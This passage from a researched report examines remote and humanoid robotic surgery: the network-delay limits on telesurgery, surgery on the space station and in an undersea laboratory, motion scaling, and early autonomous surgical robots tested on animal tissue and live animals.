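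| Between two Belgian hospitals | 20 km | 1 | 20 ms | None | Surgeon on site |
| Between two Florida hospitals, 2026 | 56 km | 1 | Not reported | None reported | Surgeon on site |

*医生在武汉、患者在雅典，跨洲际隔空手术取得成功* (李, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that several hospitals in China now regularly work together on telesurgery. At a conference in Wuhan in November 2026, surgeons operated on a patient in Athens, more than 8,000 km away. Zhang Xu, who led the research behind the randomised trial, also removed a kidney from a patient in Tibet, about 3,000 km away. The article describes the operations as successful but does not report delays or complication rates.

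For *Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026), Ben Hmido, Abder Rahim and colleagues searched 5,737 records up to August 2025 and found only one study that compared telesurgery with local surgery in living patients. In that study, distant experts planned screw paths for broken pelvises and positioned a robotic arm, but local surgeons put the screws in. The randomised trial appeared after their search. They also found no data on whether telesurgery saves money or staff.

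### How delay affects a surgeon

A surgeon working with a delay sees where the instrument was a moment ago, and may cut or pull too far and then overcorrect. The students in Ichihara and Miura's simulator tests moved a little and then waited, a method that works less well when the tissue is also moving.

In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) tested 34 people with a platform that slid back and forth 12 times a minute, about as fast as a patient breathes. If it moved smoothly 1 cm to either side, its top speed was nearly 13 mm per second. At that speed, a 100 ms delay puts the target 1.3 mm from where it appears, and a 300 ms delay puts it 3.8 mm away.

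Participants used a surgical robot to move rings between pegs and do three other tasks. The ring task took 41 seconds with no added delay, 47 seconds at 70 ms, 51 at 100 ms and 59 at 150 ms. Mistakes rose steeply only between 200 and 300 ms, perhaps because people slowed down to stay accurate at shorter delays.

Nankaku and colleagues recommend a limit of 100 ms, partly because experienced robotic surgeons with that delay performed about as well as less experienced people with none. The limit is a judgement about what is good enough, since even 70 ms slowed people down. Everyone tried the delays in increasing order, so practice could have hidden some of the effect, or tiredness could have exaggerated it.

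Other researchers have proposed much higher limits. Marescaux and colleagues estimated that about 300 ms was safe, and Nankaku and colleagues cite experiments in which other teams accepted 200, 250, 300 and even 500 ms. These experiments used stationary targets, which are easier to hit when the image is delayed. Researchers also disagree about what counts as acceptable. A delay that makes an operation 40% longer may be tolerable if the patient would otherwise get no surgery, but may be a poor choice if a surgeon is available locally.

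The limits also cover different delays. Nankaku and colleagues' 100 ms includes the network and video encoding but not the robot's mechanical delay, which they put at usually less than 100 ms. The humanoid's 156 ms includes the robot's movement but not the video, so comparing the two figures directly would overstate the humanoid's delay in one respect and understate it in another.

### Unsteady and broken connections

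Surgeons can partly learn to allow for a constant delay, but not for one that keeps changing. With this variation, called jitter, the same hand movement may appear on the screen after 100 ms one time and 300 ms the next. Nankaku and colleagues kept every delay constant and lost no data, so their limit may be too high for an unsteady connection.

A connection with a low average delay can still have dangerous interruptions. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* describes an experiment over a network of low-orbit satellites in which the connection lagged by a few seconds every five minutes, possibly when it switched between satellites. If the delay is normally 50 ms but the link stops for three seconds every five minutes, 1% of commands are affected, and these wait an extra 1.5 seconds on average. This raises the overall average by only 15 ms, to 65 ms, but in a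 90-minute operation the surgeon would lose control 18 times, for three seconds each time.

Delay can be far steadier over fibre. In the Chinese trial, its standard deviation was less than 0.1 ms on three of the four routes and 5.7 ms on the Hangzhou route. On average, each remote operation lost no more than 1.5 frames of video. During the first Kuwaiti operation, the delay exceeded 300 ms a few times, for a second or two each time, but the system switched to the backup connection, and Aldousari and colleagues report that the peaks were not noticeable. They scheduled the operations to avoid busy periods on the network, which a surgeon cannot do in an emergency.

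A robot needs a safe response when commands stop arriving. The obvious choice is to hold still, but this is harder for a humanoid than for a da Vinci because a humanoid's base can drift. This happened in San Diego, where staff were on hand to check the robot.

### A delay budget for the humanoid

The total delay is the time from the surgeon's hand movement to the surgeon seeing the result. For a humanoid at a distance, it has three main parts:

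total delay = hand to robot (156 ms) + video processing + network round trip.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so each 1,000 km of distance adds 10 ms to the round trip. Real connections are slower because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds time. A round trip between Beijing and Urumqi, a distance of 2,800 km, should take 28 ms, but Wang and colleagues measured 47.5 ms. Signals between Shanghai and Kuwait travelled about 28,000 km on the round trip, twice the straight-line distance, which explains most of the 167 ms round-trip delay.

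A geostationary satellite stays about 36,000 km above one point on the equator. A command travels up to the satellite and down to the robot, and the picture returns the same way, which takes about 480 ms in total at the speed of light. In 2002, Marescaux and colleagues cited a total delay of nearly 1.5 seconds for such links and considered them unsuitable for surgery.

For the humanoid's unmeasured video delay, the table assumes 50 ms, about what Nankaku and colleagues' video transmitter needed.

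| Connection | Network round trip | Humanoid without video delay | With 50 ms for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | 0 ms | 156 ms | 206 ms |
| 1,000 km of fibre, ideal | 10 ms | 166 ms | 216 ms |
| Beijing to Urumqi, as measured | 48 ms | 204 ms | 254 ms |
| Shanghai to Kuwait, as measured | 167 ms | 323 ms | 373 ms |
| Geostationary satellite | 480 ms | 636 ms | 686 ms |

On these assumptions, the humanoid has a delay of 206 ms without any network, which already exceeds a 200 ms limit. A 300 ms limit leaves 94 ms for the network, enough for 9,400 km of ideal fibre or about 5,500 km at the speed measured between Beijing and Urumqi. A geostationary link exceeds even the highest limit, 500 ms.

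For a rural hospital 500 km away, a good fibre connection would add less than 10 ms of delay, so speeding up the robot would help far more than improving the network. Yip's laboratory later reported a delay of about 20 ms for a G1 with da Vinci instruments. If that figure covers the whole arm, using this setup would reduce the total delay between Beijing and Urumqi from 254 to 118 ms.

Remote surgery is harder on battlefields and at disaster sites, because fibre may be damaged or absent. Marescaux and colleagues also discuss ships at sea, which UC San Diego does not mention. Ships must use a wireless link. Low-orbit satellites are close enough to keep the basic delay short, but the Starlink experiment suggests that interruptions could make surgery unsafe.

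### Who must still be with the patient

A fast connection carries only the surgeon's decisions and hand movements to the patient. A person or machine at the patient's side still has to do the following jobs, and the humanoid tests so far give clearer evidence for some than for others on whether a robot could take them over.

| Job | What humanoids have done so far |
|---|---|
| Giving and monitoring the anaesthetic | Squeezed a ventilation bag well on a mannequin, but needed help to place a breathing tube |
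| Making the incisions and placing the ports | People did this in both pigs |
| Holding the camera and retracting tissue | Did both briefly in one pig, and held the camera throughout an operation on a cadaver |
| Changing tools and cleaning the camera | A human assistant did most of this in the pigs |
| Applying clips | People did this because the robot had no suitable tool |
| Recalibrating and moving the robot | Surgeons and engineers did this together |
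| Switching to open surgery in an emergency | Neither pig needed it |

The biggest problem for the argument that remote surgery improves access is that it isn't safe without a surgeon on site who can open the abdomen and stop heavy bleeding. A hospital that has such a surgeon gains little from a distant colleague removing a gallbladder through a robot.

Telesurgery makes more sense for operations that need a specialist. A general surgeon in Tibet might be able to deal with an emergency but have little experience of keyhole kidney removal. With a specialist operating remotely, the patient could be treated close to home while the local surgeon stands by. Gallbladder removal is one of the operations for which remote expertise is least valuable.

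The published trials have not shown that telesurgery reaches people who lack care. The Kuwaiti hospital had already done more than 2,000 robotic urology operations, and its remote surgeon was the patients' own urologist, who operated from the robot manufacturer's headquarters in Shanghai. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of their patients came from outside the hospitals' areas, so some presumably still had to travel for remote surgery.

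Liang and colleagues make a reasonable case for humanoids in *LapSurgie*, arguing that telesurgery research overlooks how hard it is to get a surgical robot into a poorly equipped hospital and run it there. Yip also argues, according to UC San Diego, that special operating rooms and large teams would be too expensive in remote areas. If humanoids also did the bedside work, a small hospital could share a pool of distant operators with many others, even if every robot still needed a person to control it.

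In Cho and colleagues' cadaver operation, a separate operator controlled the robot that held the camera, so a different person did the job but the number of people stayed the same. To help a short-staffed hospital, the robots would also have to become reliable enough to run without engineers on site.

Replacing the bedside team with teleoperated robots would also create a new danger, because a failed connection would cut off the surgeon and all the assistants at once. The site would therefore need a backup that does not depend on the connection, either a capable person or a robot that could make the patient safe on its own. Until such a robot exists, humanoids could reduce the number of people at the bedside but could not safely replace all of them.

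### Licences and liability

Marescaux and colleagues asked in 2002 whether a surgeon should be liable for harm caused by a delay or an equipment failure, and which country's law should apply. They proposed an international committee to settle such questions. More than two decades later, Ben Hmido and colleagues list licensing, cross-border practice, data protection and responsibility for poor outcomes as unresolved.

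The Kuwaiti team avoided much of the legal difficulty because responsibility for any harm lay with its own members, including the remote surgeon, and patients consented after learning what the surgeons at each end would do. A foreign surgeon with no local licence would be a harder case. A humanoid could add disputes, because the makers of the robot, the hand-held tools and the control software might blame each other or the network provider.

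Vattikuti Foundation (2025) reports that surgeons and companies published guidelines in June 2025 on the basic requirements for safe remote surgery. In the US, telesurgery remains at the research stage. Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, describes companies preparing for when it becomes a practical option for more patients.

### Testing a humanoid at a distance

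UC San Diego said in July 2026 that the team was working to reduce delay as it explored operating over longer distances to reach remote communities, but gave no distance or date. The team could learn much about the effects of network problems without a long-distance trial. Nankaku and colleagues used a network simulator to add delays between the console and the robot, and the same method could add jitter and dropped connections to the humanoid's peg task.

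An animal trial would be the next step, and one has already been done with a dedicated surgical robot. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* describes stomach operations on three live pigs between Singapore and Japan, about 5,000 km apart, with delays of 107 to 132 ms. A similar trial with a humanoid should record the delay and also how often the bedside team has to step in, because the case for using humanoids in remote places depends on needing fewer skilled people there.

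## Experiments and physical limits bearing on surgery in space

Liu suggested that humanoids could operate in space, telling UC San Diego that their low cost and small size make them easy to deploy anywhere from rural areas "to the battlefield, and even to space". Cockerill reported the same idea, adding that the robot is easier to transport. Liang and colleagues did not test their robot in weightlessness or with the delay of a space link. Other robots have been tested for those problems on the International Space Station, in an undersea laboratory and on aircraft.

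### How delay grows with distance

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so distance sets a minimum delay that better equipment cannot reduce:

round-trip delay = 2 × distance ÷ 299,792 km per second.

A radio signal takes 2.56 seconds to travel to the Moon, about 384,400 km away, and back. Mars is about 56 million km away at its closest and 402 million km at its farthest, according to *Robot-assisted surgery in space* (Pantalone, Faini and colleagues, 2021), so the round trip takes 6.3 to 44.7 minutes.

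The minimum round-trip delay for signals to the space station is about 480 ms, the same as for a geostationary link between two places on Earth. The station orbits only about 400 km up, and light could travel there and back in under 3 ms. But the station is in range of any one ground antenna only briefly on each pass, so NASA relays the signals through satellites at geostationary height. *Surgery for interplanetary space missions*, a review by Khanna, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a typical delay of 500 ms.

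The humanoid would add its own 156 ms, plus perhaps 50 ms for video:

| Where the patient is | Delay from the link | Total with the humanoid | What a surgeon on Earth could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | Control it directly, but slowly and with pauses |
| Moon | 2.6 s | 2.8 s | Move and wait |
| Mars | 6–45 min | 6–45 min | Give advice, but not control the robot |

In direct control, the surgeon moves continuously while watching the instruments. Even the delay on the link to the station is five times the 100 ms limit that Nankaku and colleagues recommend. With longer delays, operators move, then wait to see the result, as Ichihara and Miura's students did. According to Richter, Orosco and Yip's *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019), an engineer named Ferrell described this strategy in 1965.

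If a stitch takes 50 movements and a surgeon on Earth waits to see the result of each one, stitching a patient on the Moon would involve a little over two minutes of waiting per stitch. This is tedious but possible if the patient is stable. For a patient on Mars, the wait would be more than five hours at best and 37 hours at worst. The delay on real links to the Moon may be longer than the speed of light implies. *On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* (2020) gives a range of 3 to 10 seconds.

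Predictive displays might help by showing the operator where the robot should be now, before the real picture arrives. Pantalone and colleagues put the limit for these displays at a delay of about 2 seconds, slightly shorter than the delay to the Moon. Richter and colleagues doubt that the displays would work in surgery at all, because software cannot reliably predict how soft tissue will move.

Remote surgery from Earth is therefore most practical near Earth, where astronauts need it least because they can return for treatment. The station always has a spacecraft ready to bring its crew home, and NASA carried out the first medical evacuation from it in early 2026. A crew on the way to Mars could not turn back in time.

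### A small robot on the space station

In 2024, surgeons in Nebraska controlled a version of MIRA, a miniature surgical robot, aboard the International Space Station. The robot is a tube with a grasper on one arm, scissors on the other and a camera between them. It worked inside a closed locker about the size of a microwave oven, after an astronaut removed its packing foam and connected it.

The robot first cut rubber bands by following a pre-programmed path. On 10 February, six surgeons took turns controlling it, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Surgical robot passes space test with flying colors* (2024). They had ten bands and could cut each one at the front and the back. For each cut, they had to grasp the band, pull it tight and snip it without leaving loose pieces, which could endanger the station.

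One of them, Theodoros Voloyiannis, said in NASA's podcast interview *Robotic Surgery in Space* (2024) that the delay varied between about 0.65 and 0.85 seconds. At the lower end, control felt close to normal, but at the upper end Voloyiannis had to wait after each movement. Depth was also hard to judge, so Voloyiannis watched the instrument's shadow narrow on the band as the instrument got closer.

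Shane Farritor, who led the robot's development and co-founded the company that sells MIRA, said all six surgeons completed their tasks. This is good evidence that a surgeon on Earth can make simple cuts in orbit, but much weaker evidence about surgery, because rubber bands do not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot and its target were in the same small box. In March 2026, Khanna and colleagues were still awaiting formal results comparing the robot's performance in orbit and on Earth.

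### Trials under the sea and in the air

NASA had tested remote surgery much earlier in Aquarius, an undersea laboratory about 18 m below the surface. *Evaluation of Teleoperated Surgical Robots in an Enclosed Undersea Environment* (Doarn, Anvari and colleagues, 2009) reports on three missions there, in 2004, 2006 and 2007. People inside the laboratory have their normal weight, so these trials tested isolation and delay but not weightlessness.

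On the 2004 mission, crew members with minimal surgical training performed a keyhole gallbladder removal on a simulated body while surgeons in Canada coached them remotely, a method called telementoring. Telementoring tolerates delay much better than remote control does, because the person holding the instruments can react immediately when something goes wrong.

The 2006 mission tested direct control of a surgical robot called the M7, with delays of up to 3 seconds to imitate a link to the Moon. The operators were able to stitch, but one knot took 10 minutes. In 2007, a surgeon used the M7 to guide an ultrasound probe and choose a target, and the robot then inserted a needle by itself.

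Researchers also tested the M7 on parabolic flights, in which an aircraft repeatedly climbs and dives to produce 20 to 25 seconds of weightlessness each time. Changes in acceleration push on the operator's hands as well as on the robot, so the team measured the acceleration and added resistance to the hand controllers to compensate. Operators found stitching much easier with this compensation while the acceleration was changing, but not during steady weightlessness. Compensation may therefore be more useful in an aircraft or a manoeuvring spacecraft than in a stable orbit.

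### Motion scaling

The MIRA engineers partly compensated for delay with motion scaling, which the da Vinci also uses to shrink the surgeon's hand movements. At a scale of 0.2, a 10 mm hand movement moves the instrument tip 2 mm.

Scaling helps because it shortens the overshoot, the distance the tip travels past its target before the picture catches up. This is roughly

overshoot = scale × hand speed × delay.

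With a hand speed of 50 mm per second and a delay of 0.75 seconds, the tip overshoots by 11 mm at a scale of 0.3 and by less than 4 mm at 0.1. But the hand has to travel further at the smaller scale, so at the same hand speed, moving the tip 60 mm takes 4 seconds at 0.3 and 12 seconds at 0.1, plus the time spent using the clutch.

Richter and colleagues measured this trade-off with 17 people, who used a da Vinci to move rings between pegs. Everyone did the task without added delay and then with a delay of 750 ms, close to what the MIRA surgeons later experienced. Two standard settings kept the scale at 0.3 or 0.2. The researchers compared these with three alternatives:

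- **Constant scaling** kept the scale at 0.1.
- **Positional scaling** reduced the scale from 0.2 to as little as 0.1 as the instrument approached a peg.
- **Velocity scaling** started at 0.1 and raised the scale when the hand moved faster, much as a computer mouse does.

Penalties ranged from 1 point for touching a peg to 20 for knocking one down. The averages were:

| Setting | Penalty points, no delay | Penalty points, 750 ms | Time, no delay | Time, 750 ms |
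|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 40 s | 106 s |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 44 s | 93 s |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 73 s | 131 s |
| Positional | 6.1 | 12.3 | 60 s | 116 s |
| Velocity | 4.8 | 9.3 | 53 s | 113 s |

Under delay, velocity scaling cut penalties by 29% compared with a constant scale of 0.2, but people took 22% longer. It was as accurate as a constant scale of 0.1 and faster, because people could still cross open space quickly. Positional scaling did less well, probably because it did not account for the other instrument. People often dropped rings while passing them between the instruments, away from the pegs, where the scale stayed high.

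Scaling recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to the delay. With velocity scaling, they still collected about twice as many penalty points as they did without delay. The true effect of the delay may be larger, since everyone did the delayed trials second and had more practice by then. Richter and colleagues also point out that 16 of the 17 participants made their fewest errors with one of the new settings, but three of the five settings were new, so chance alone would produce about ten.

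Yip's laboratory later looked for the best scale at each delay. In *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (2025), Lim, Richter and colleagues had ten people without telesurgery experience use a computer mouse to move a simulated instrument between targets. Scales of 0.4 or less reduced errors whenever there was a delay. The lowest scales also slowed people down, except at 750 ms, where correcting overshoots took so long that moving slowly added little time. The best scale generally fell as the delay rose, but it differed between people and depended on how heavily the researchers weighted safety against speed. Lim and colleagues therefore propose fitting the scale to each surgeon.

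The same method should work on a humanoid, whose software already scales the surgeon's movements. But the method cannot shrink movements the surgeon did not command. If an error in the port's estimated position made the tip drift at 5 mm per second, it would travel at least 3.5 mm on the station and 14 mm on the Moon before a correction could reach it.

### What weightlessness changes

Reviewers disagree about how much harder surgery is in weightlessness. Pantalone and colleagues consider it feasible but more difficult than on Earth. Khanna and colleagues are more optimistic, if the crew secures the surgeon, the patient and the instruments. They cite tests in which surgeons stitched about as well as on the ground, though more slowly. But they also cite a 2004 study of 20 surgeons who completed fewer keyhole tasks in weightlessness, perhaps because they had too little practice.

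Nearly all of this evidence comes from short parabolic flights. The exception is a 16-day space shuttle mission in 1998, on which crew members operated on rats, according to *Surgery in the Next Space Missions*. Khanna and colleagues report that the crew members' dexterity was not much affected. But the two operators were a doctor and a veterinarian who had trained for nearly two years, so less experienced astronauts might struggle more.

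In weightlessness, surface tension tends to hold blood against tissue in domes, although blood from an artery can spray into droplets. Keyhole surgery protects the cabin by keeping most of the blood inside the patient, but blood can spread over organs in sheets and hide them from the camera.

The mesentery, a membrane that attaches the bowel to the back of the abdomen, keeps the bowel partly in place. In pigs on parabolic flights, the abdomen became rounder, which left more room at the front. But in another experiment, the bowel rose far enough that researchers considered it unsafe to put a drainage tube through the abdominal wall. Placing the ports, which people did by hand in San Diego, could carry a similar risk.

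Sterility is harder to maintain in weightlessness because dust and skin particles float instead of settling. Researchers have tried enclosing the wound in a canopy with armholes, or in a clear dome filled with circulating saline. The dome worked with simulated bleeding on a suborbital flight. A humanoid's bulky hands and forearms might not fit inside such an enclosure, and gloves over the arms would do little to stop contamination from the rest of the robot.

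Heat would be another problem. The G1 sometimes overheated even on Earth. In weightlessness, warm air does not rise, so motors cool more slowly unless fans or metal parts carry the heat away.

The problem most specific to a humanoid is that pulling on the patient also pulls the robot towards the patient. On Earth, the robot's weight presses its feet to the floor, and friction keeps them from sliding. If friction can resist a force equal to half that weight, a 27 kg robot can withstand a sideways pull of about 130 newtons. The limit falls to about 22 newtons on the Moon and to zero in orbit, where a steady 5-newton pull would move a free-floating robot 9 cm towards the patient in one second.

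Even without touching anything, the robot would shift when it moved its arm. If it swung a 2 kg section of the arm 10 cm to the right, the rest of its body would move about 7 mm to the left. If the San Diego software did not detect that shift, its calculated tip position would be about 12 mm off, with 25 cm of the tool outside the port and 15 cm inside.

Clamping the robot's feet would stop it from floating away, but its legs could still flex. Clamping the torso instead would hold the arms steadier but make the legs useless during surgery.

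### A humanoid or a smaller surgical robot

The G1 is small by hospital standards but not by the standards of robots designed for remote places:

| Robot | Mass | Space-related surgical tests |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 0.9 kg | Cut rubber bands on the space station |
| RAVEN | 22 kg | Basic keyhole tasks in the undersea laboratory |
| Unitree G1 | 27 or 35 kg, depending on the source | None by the San Diego team |
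| Typical dedicated hospital system | 820 kg | None in these trials |

A crew could carry a MIRA, a spare and a large supply of other medical equipment for the mass of one G1. Each robot also needs a console, which could stay on Earth with a remote surgeon but would have to travel with the crew on a Mars mission.

Khanna and colleagues nevertheless argue for a robot with several uses. They cite an estimate of one emergency every 2.4 years for a crew of seven, so a robot built only for surgery would spend nearly all its time in storage. One that also handled experiments would be used often enough to justify carrying it, and the crew would stay in practice with its controls. A humanoid could also help with more kinds of injury than MIRA, which works only inside the body. For example, a humanoid might hold a splint or an ultrasound probe.

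The argument is convincing if the humanoid is going anyway, because using it for surgery would then add only the mass of the tools, mounts and console. If surgery is the main reason for taking it, MIRA is the better choice. A general-purpose robot could also wear out or break during routine work and be unavailable in an emergency.

NASA kept a humanoid robot, Robonaut 2, on the International Space Station from 2011 to 2018. In ground tests, a surgeon wearing virtual reality goggles and touch-feedback gloves used the same type of robot to perform ultrasound imaging and to look down the throat before placing a breathing tube. Its large hands and incomplete wrist control limited what it could do. Both tasks are assistants' jobs, and a humanoid might be more useful passing instruments to a crew member than replacing a small surgical robot.

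A G1 could not go to space as it is. Its electronics would need radiation shielding, which would add mass, and its plastics and coatings would have to meet limits on flammability and on the gases they release into the cabin. On the way to Mars, the robot would also need either a trained operator on board or enough autonomy to work without one.

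## Experiments in autonomous surgery

The surgeon made every decision in the San Diego pig operations, but Yip hopes that later humanoids will make some of their own. Non-humanoid robots have already begun to do so. In 2025, a research da Vinci clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human intervention. By September 2026, robots running learned software had also done parts of operations on live pigs and rabbits.

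### A scale of surgical autonomy

Researchers often describe surgical autonomy with a six-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. It runs from manual control at Level 0 to full autonomy at Level 5, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains. The definitions below follow a version that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2017.

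| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or limits movements while the surgeon keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a task, such as a row of stitches, that the surgeon starts |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Plans a task and carries it out once the surgeon has chosen or approved the plan |
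| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Does the whole operation without a person |

The pig operations were at Level 0 autonomy. The surgeon directed every tool movement, and the software only calculated the joint positions needed to produce it. The computer in a da Vinci robot does similar work, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* also classifies most commercial surgical robots as Level 0.

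The scale ranks robots by how independently they operate, not by the difficulty of the task, so a robot that places a single clip by itself ranks above a surgeon-controlled humanoid that dissects out a whole gallbladder.

### Clipping and cutting without a surgeon

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, July 2025), from Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins, reports an experiment in which software controlled a research da Vinci through the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal. The software learned by imitation. The robot recorded camera pictures and instrument movements while people operated it, and the team then trained a model, called a policy, to produce similar movements from similar pictures.

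*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of about 20 hours of demonstrations, more than 18,000 in all, on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, performed the demonstrations. They recorded hundreds on each gallbladder by using clips that did not lock and stopping the scissors before the blades closed. Only the last demonstration of each task used a working clip or made a real cut.

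The group divided the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on one tube and cuts it, returning to a starting position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats these steps for the other tube.

The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), describes a system with two policies. The high-level policy uses camera images to produce two instructions in words, a task instruction for the next clip or cut and a corrective one such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also sets a flag that determines which instruction reaches the low-level policy, which turns the words into instrument movements. To teach the system to recover from mistakes, the demonstrators deliberately started some recordings with one, such as a missed grasp, and then corrected it.

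Recovery matters because errors accumulate over a long procedure. If each task goes wrong 5% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of completing all 17 tasks is 0.95¹⁷, or 42%. If the robot recovers from 90% of errors, only 0.5% of tasks fail and the chance rises to 92%.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data, and it completed every task on all of them without human help. Videos show the robot correcting itself after the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, after it overshot a tube, and after the grasper missed the gallbladder. The robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. It learned from ordinary colour video and needed no infrared markers or 3D scanners,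 according to *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Optosurgical operate on animal organs*.

Eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the calculation used earlier for the two pigs. The result is stronger than this calculation shows, because each success required 17 tasks in sequence. However, eight gallbladders cannot include many unusual ones.

The experiment also left out most of the operation. Nobody had to place ports, inflate an abdomen, free the gallbladder from the liver or stop any bleeding. Dye changes the colour of tissue, but it does not well up from a cut artery and hide it. Hansen and colleagues explain how people prepared the organs for the training recordings:

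- They dissected the tissue until the duct and artery were clearly visible.
- They used a third robot arm and a rack to hold the gallbladder still and almost upright.
- They excluded about 10% of the organs because the duct and artery crossed, the artery branched, or the anatomy was otherwise abnormal.

The third point limits the result most. The task labels refer to a "left tube", typically the duct, and a "right tube", typically the artery. A policy trained this way learns to clip two tubes that a person has already exposed and judged normal, but not to decide whether a tube is the cystic duct. The worst injuries happen when the main bile duct is mistaken for the cystic duct.

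In San Diego, the robot dissected and freed the gallbladder while people did the clipping. At Johns Hopkins, these roles were almost exactly reversed, with the robot doing the clipping after people had done the dissection.

### Autonomous work on live animals

A live animal is a much harder test because it breathes and bleeds. CUHK announced in August 2025 that its system had, on its own, pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. The team trained the policy by trial and error in a simulator, then ran it on a real surgical robot without retraining it on real tissue. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* lists a separate visual controller that uses the camera image to guide the instrument.

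The MedTech Spectrum headline *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* is misleading because "clinical" suggests human patients. The tests used pig stomach tissue and one live pig, according to the article. The three tasks are useful parts of many operations but do not make up a complete operation.

The Chinese company MicroPort MedBot says its Toumai robot clipped and cut a bile duct in a live 30 kg pig on 24 December 2025, according to *医疗机器人产业资讯* (2026), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University newsletter. As in SRT-H, one layer of the software made decisions and another carried them out. The robot succeeded at 88% of the steps on the first attempt and corrected the rest as it went. Without corrections, a success rate of 88% per step would give only an 11% chance of completing a 17-step procedure.

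It is unclear how much people helped. The headline of Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) says there was no human assistance, but the article says the robot did "nearly the entire procedure". Neither account says who placed the ports, exposed the duct or changed the tools. tech360.tv reports that the robot used a model called Neuron, and Firstpost says its training material included thousands of surgical videos. All of this comes from the company and press reports, with no supporting scientific paper, so it is much weaker evidence than the Johns Hopkins result, even though the animal was alive.

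In the most detailed live-animal study, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix. They fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments to record each tool's tilt, depth and jaw opening. The surgeon worked on four live rabbits and rehearsed the cut many times without electric current before making it. This produced 849 usable recordings totalling 135 minutes.

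The policy then controlled two general-purpose robot arms on four other rabbits. It planned 16 short movements at a time, carried out the first three and planned again. In three rabbits, it grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with an electrically heated tool in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and people finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived a week of observation.

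A surgeon still had a large role, placing the instruments, handing over control, and pressing a key to tell the policy which of four phases it was in. The surgeon could also take back control at any moment. The team had built software to recognise the phase, but during surgery it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The policy could make the right movements, but the system could not reliably determine when to make them.

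Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the arm's controller rather than the policy. That is fair when judging the policy, but the failure still counts when judging whether the whole system would work for a patient.

They also believe that this was the first time a learned policy had operated an electrosurgical tool in a live animal. The Chinese company Tuodao may have done so earlier. The Shanghai newsletter reports that on 30 January 2026 Tuodao's robot, controlled by a model that reproduced experts' actions, used a grasper and an electric hook together to seal and cut tissue in a live animal. Tuodao's claim is also a company announcement, so it is hard to settle which came first.

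Autonomous surgery has advanced furthest in short, narrow tasks. The same newsletter describes an eye-surgery robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that injected the retina or its blood vessels. Every injection succeeded in artificial eyes, eyes from dead pigs and the eyes of live animals. The robot's average positioning error was 80% smaller than that of a surgeon working by hand and 55% smaller than that of a surgeon using a teleoperated robot.

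### A new body and a learned policy

In the humanoid experiment, a surgeon controlled a new type of robot. SRT-H used a learned policy to control a type of robot that surgeons had used for years. The rabbit study falls between the two because it also used a learned policy, but on general-purpose arms.

| | San Diego humanoid | SRT-H | Rabbit study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Unitree G1 | Research da Vinci | Two general-purpose arms |
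| Subjects | Two live pigs | Eight gallbladders from dead pigs | Four live rabbits |
| Who moved the instruments | Surgeon | Policy | Policy |
| Who chose the next step | Surgeon | Policy | Surgeon |
| Work done through the robot | Dissecting, freeing the gallbladder | Clipping and cutting | Grasping, lifting and cutting |
| Approximate level of autonomy | 0 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

Kim and colleagues call their result "step-level autonomy". It falls between two levels of autonomy because the policy performed a long series of tasks by itself, but in an order that people had set.

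Neither line of work shows that an autonomous humanoid could perform surgery. The humanoid succeeded because a surgeon watched the screen and corrected its errors, and SRT-H relied on a robot with a mechanically fixed pivot and accurate instruments. An autonomous humanoid would have neither the surgeon's corrections nor that hardware.

The humanoid's delay may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because software can allow for a constant delay. The arms in the rabbit study took 85 milliseconds to start responding to a command and then caught up gradually, with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. The team measured the delay and partly compensated for it, and the policy still worked.

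Position errors are a bigger worry. Yee and colleagues first tested their designs in a simulator, where a policy trained on recordings whose depth readings lagged about a third of a second behind the tilt readings lifted the appendix in 19% of runs instead of 81%. The error in recorded depth was only 2.7 mm during movement, while the G1's circles were off by about 10 mm. A policy trained and run on the same humanoid might learn to compensate for a constant error, but the G1's base drifted during surgery, so its errors changed.

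Researchers could test this cheaply by training a policy on a G1 and repeating the Johns Hopkins clipping test on gallbladders from dead pigs. They could then compare the G1's success rate with the Johns Hopkins result.

### Yip's case for humanoids as a route to autonomy

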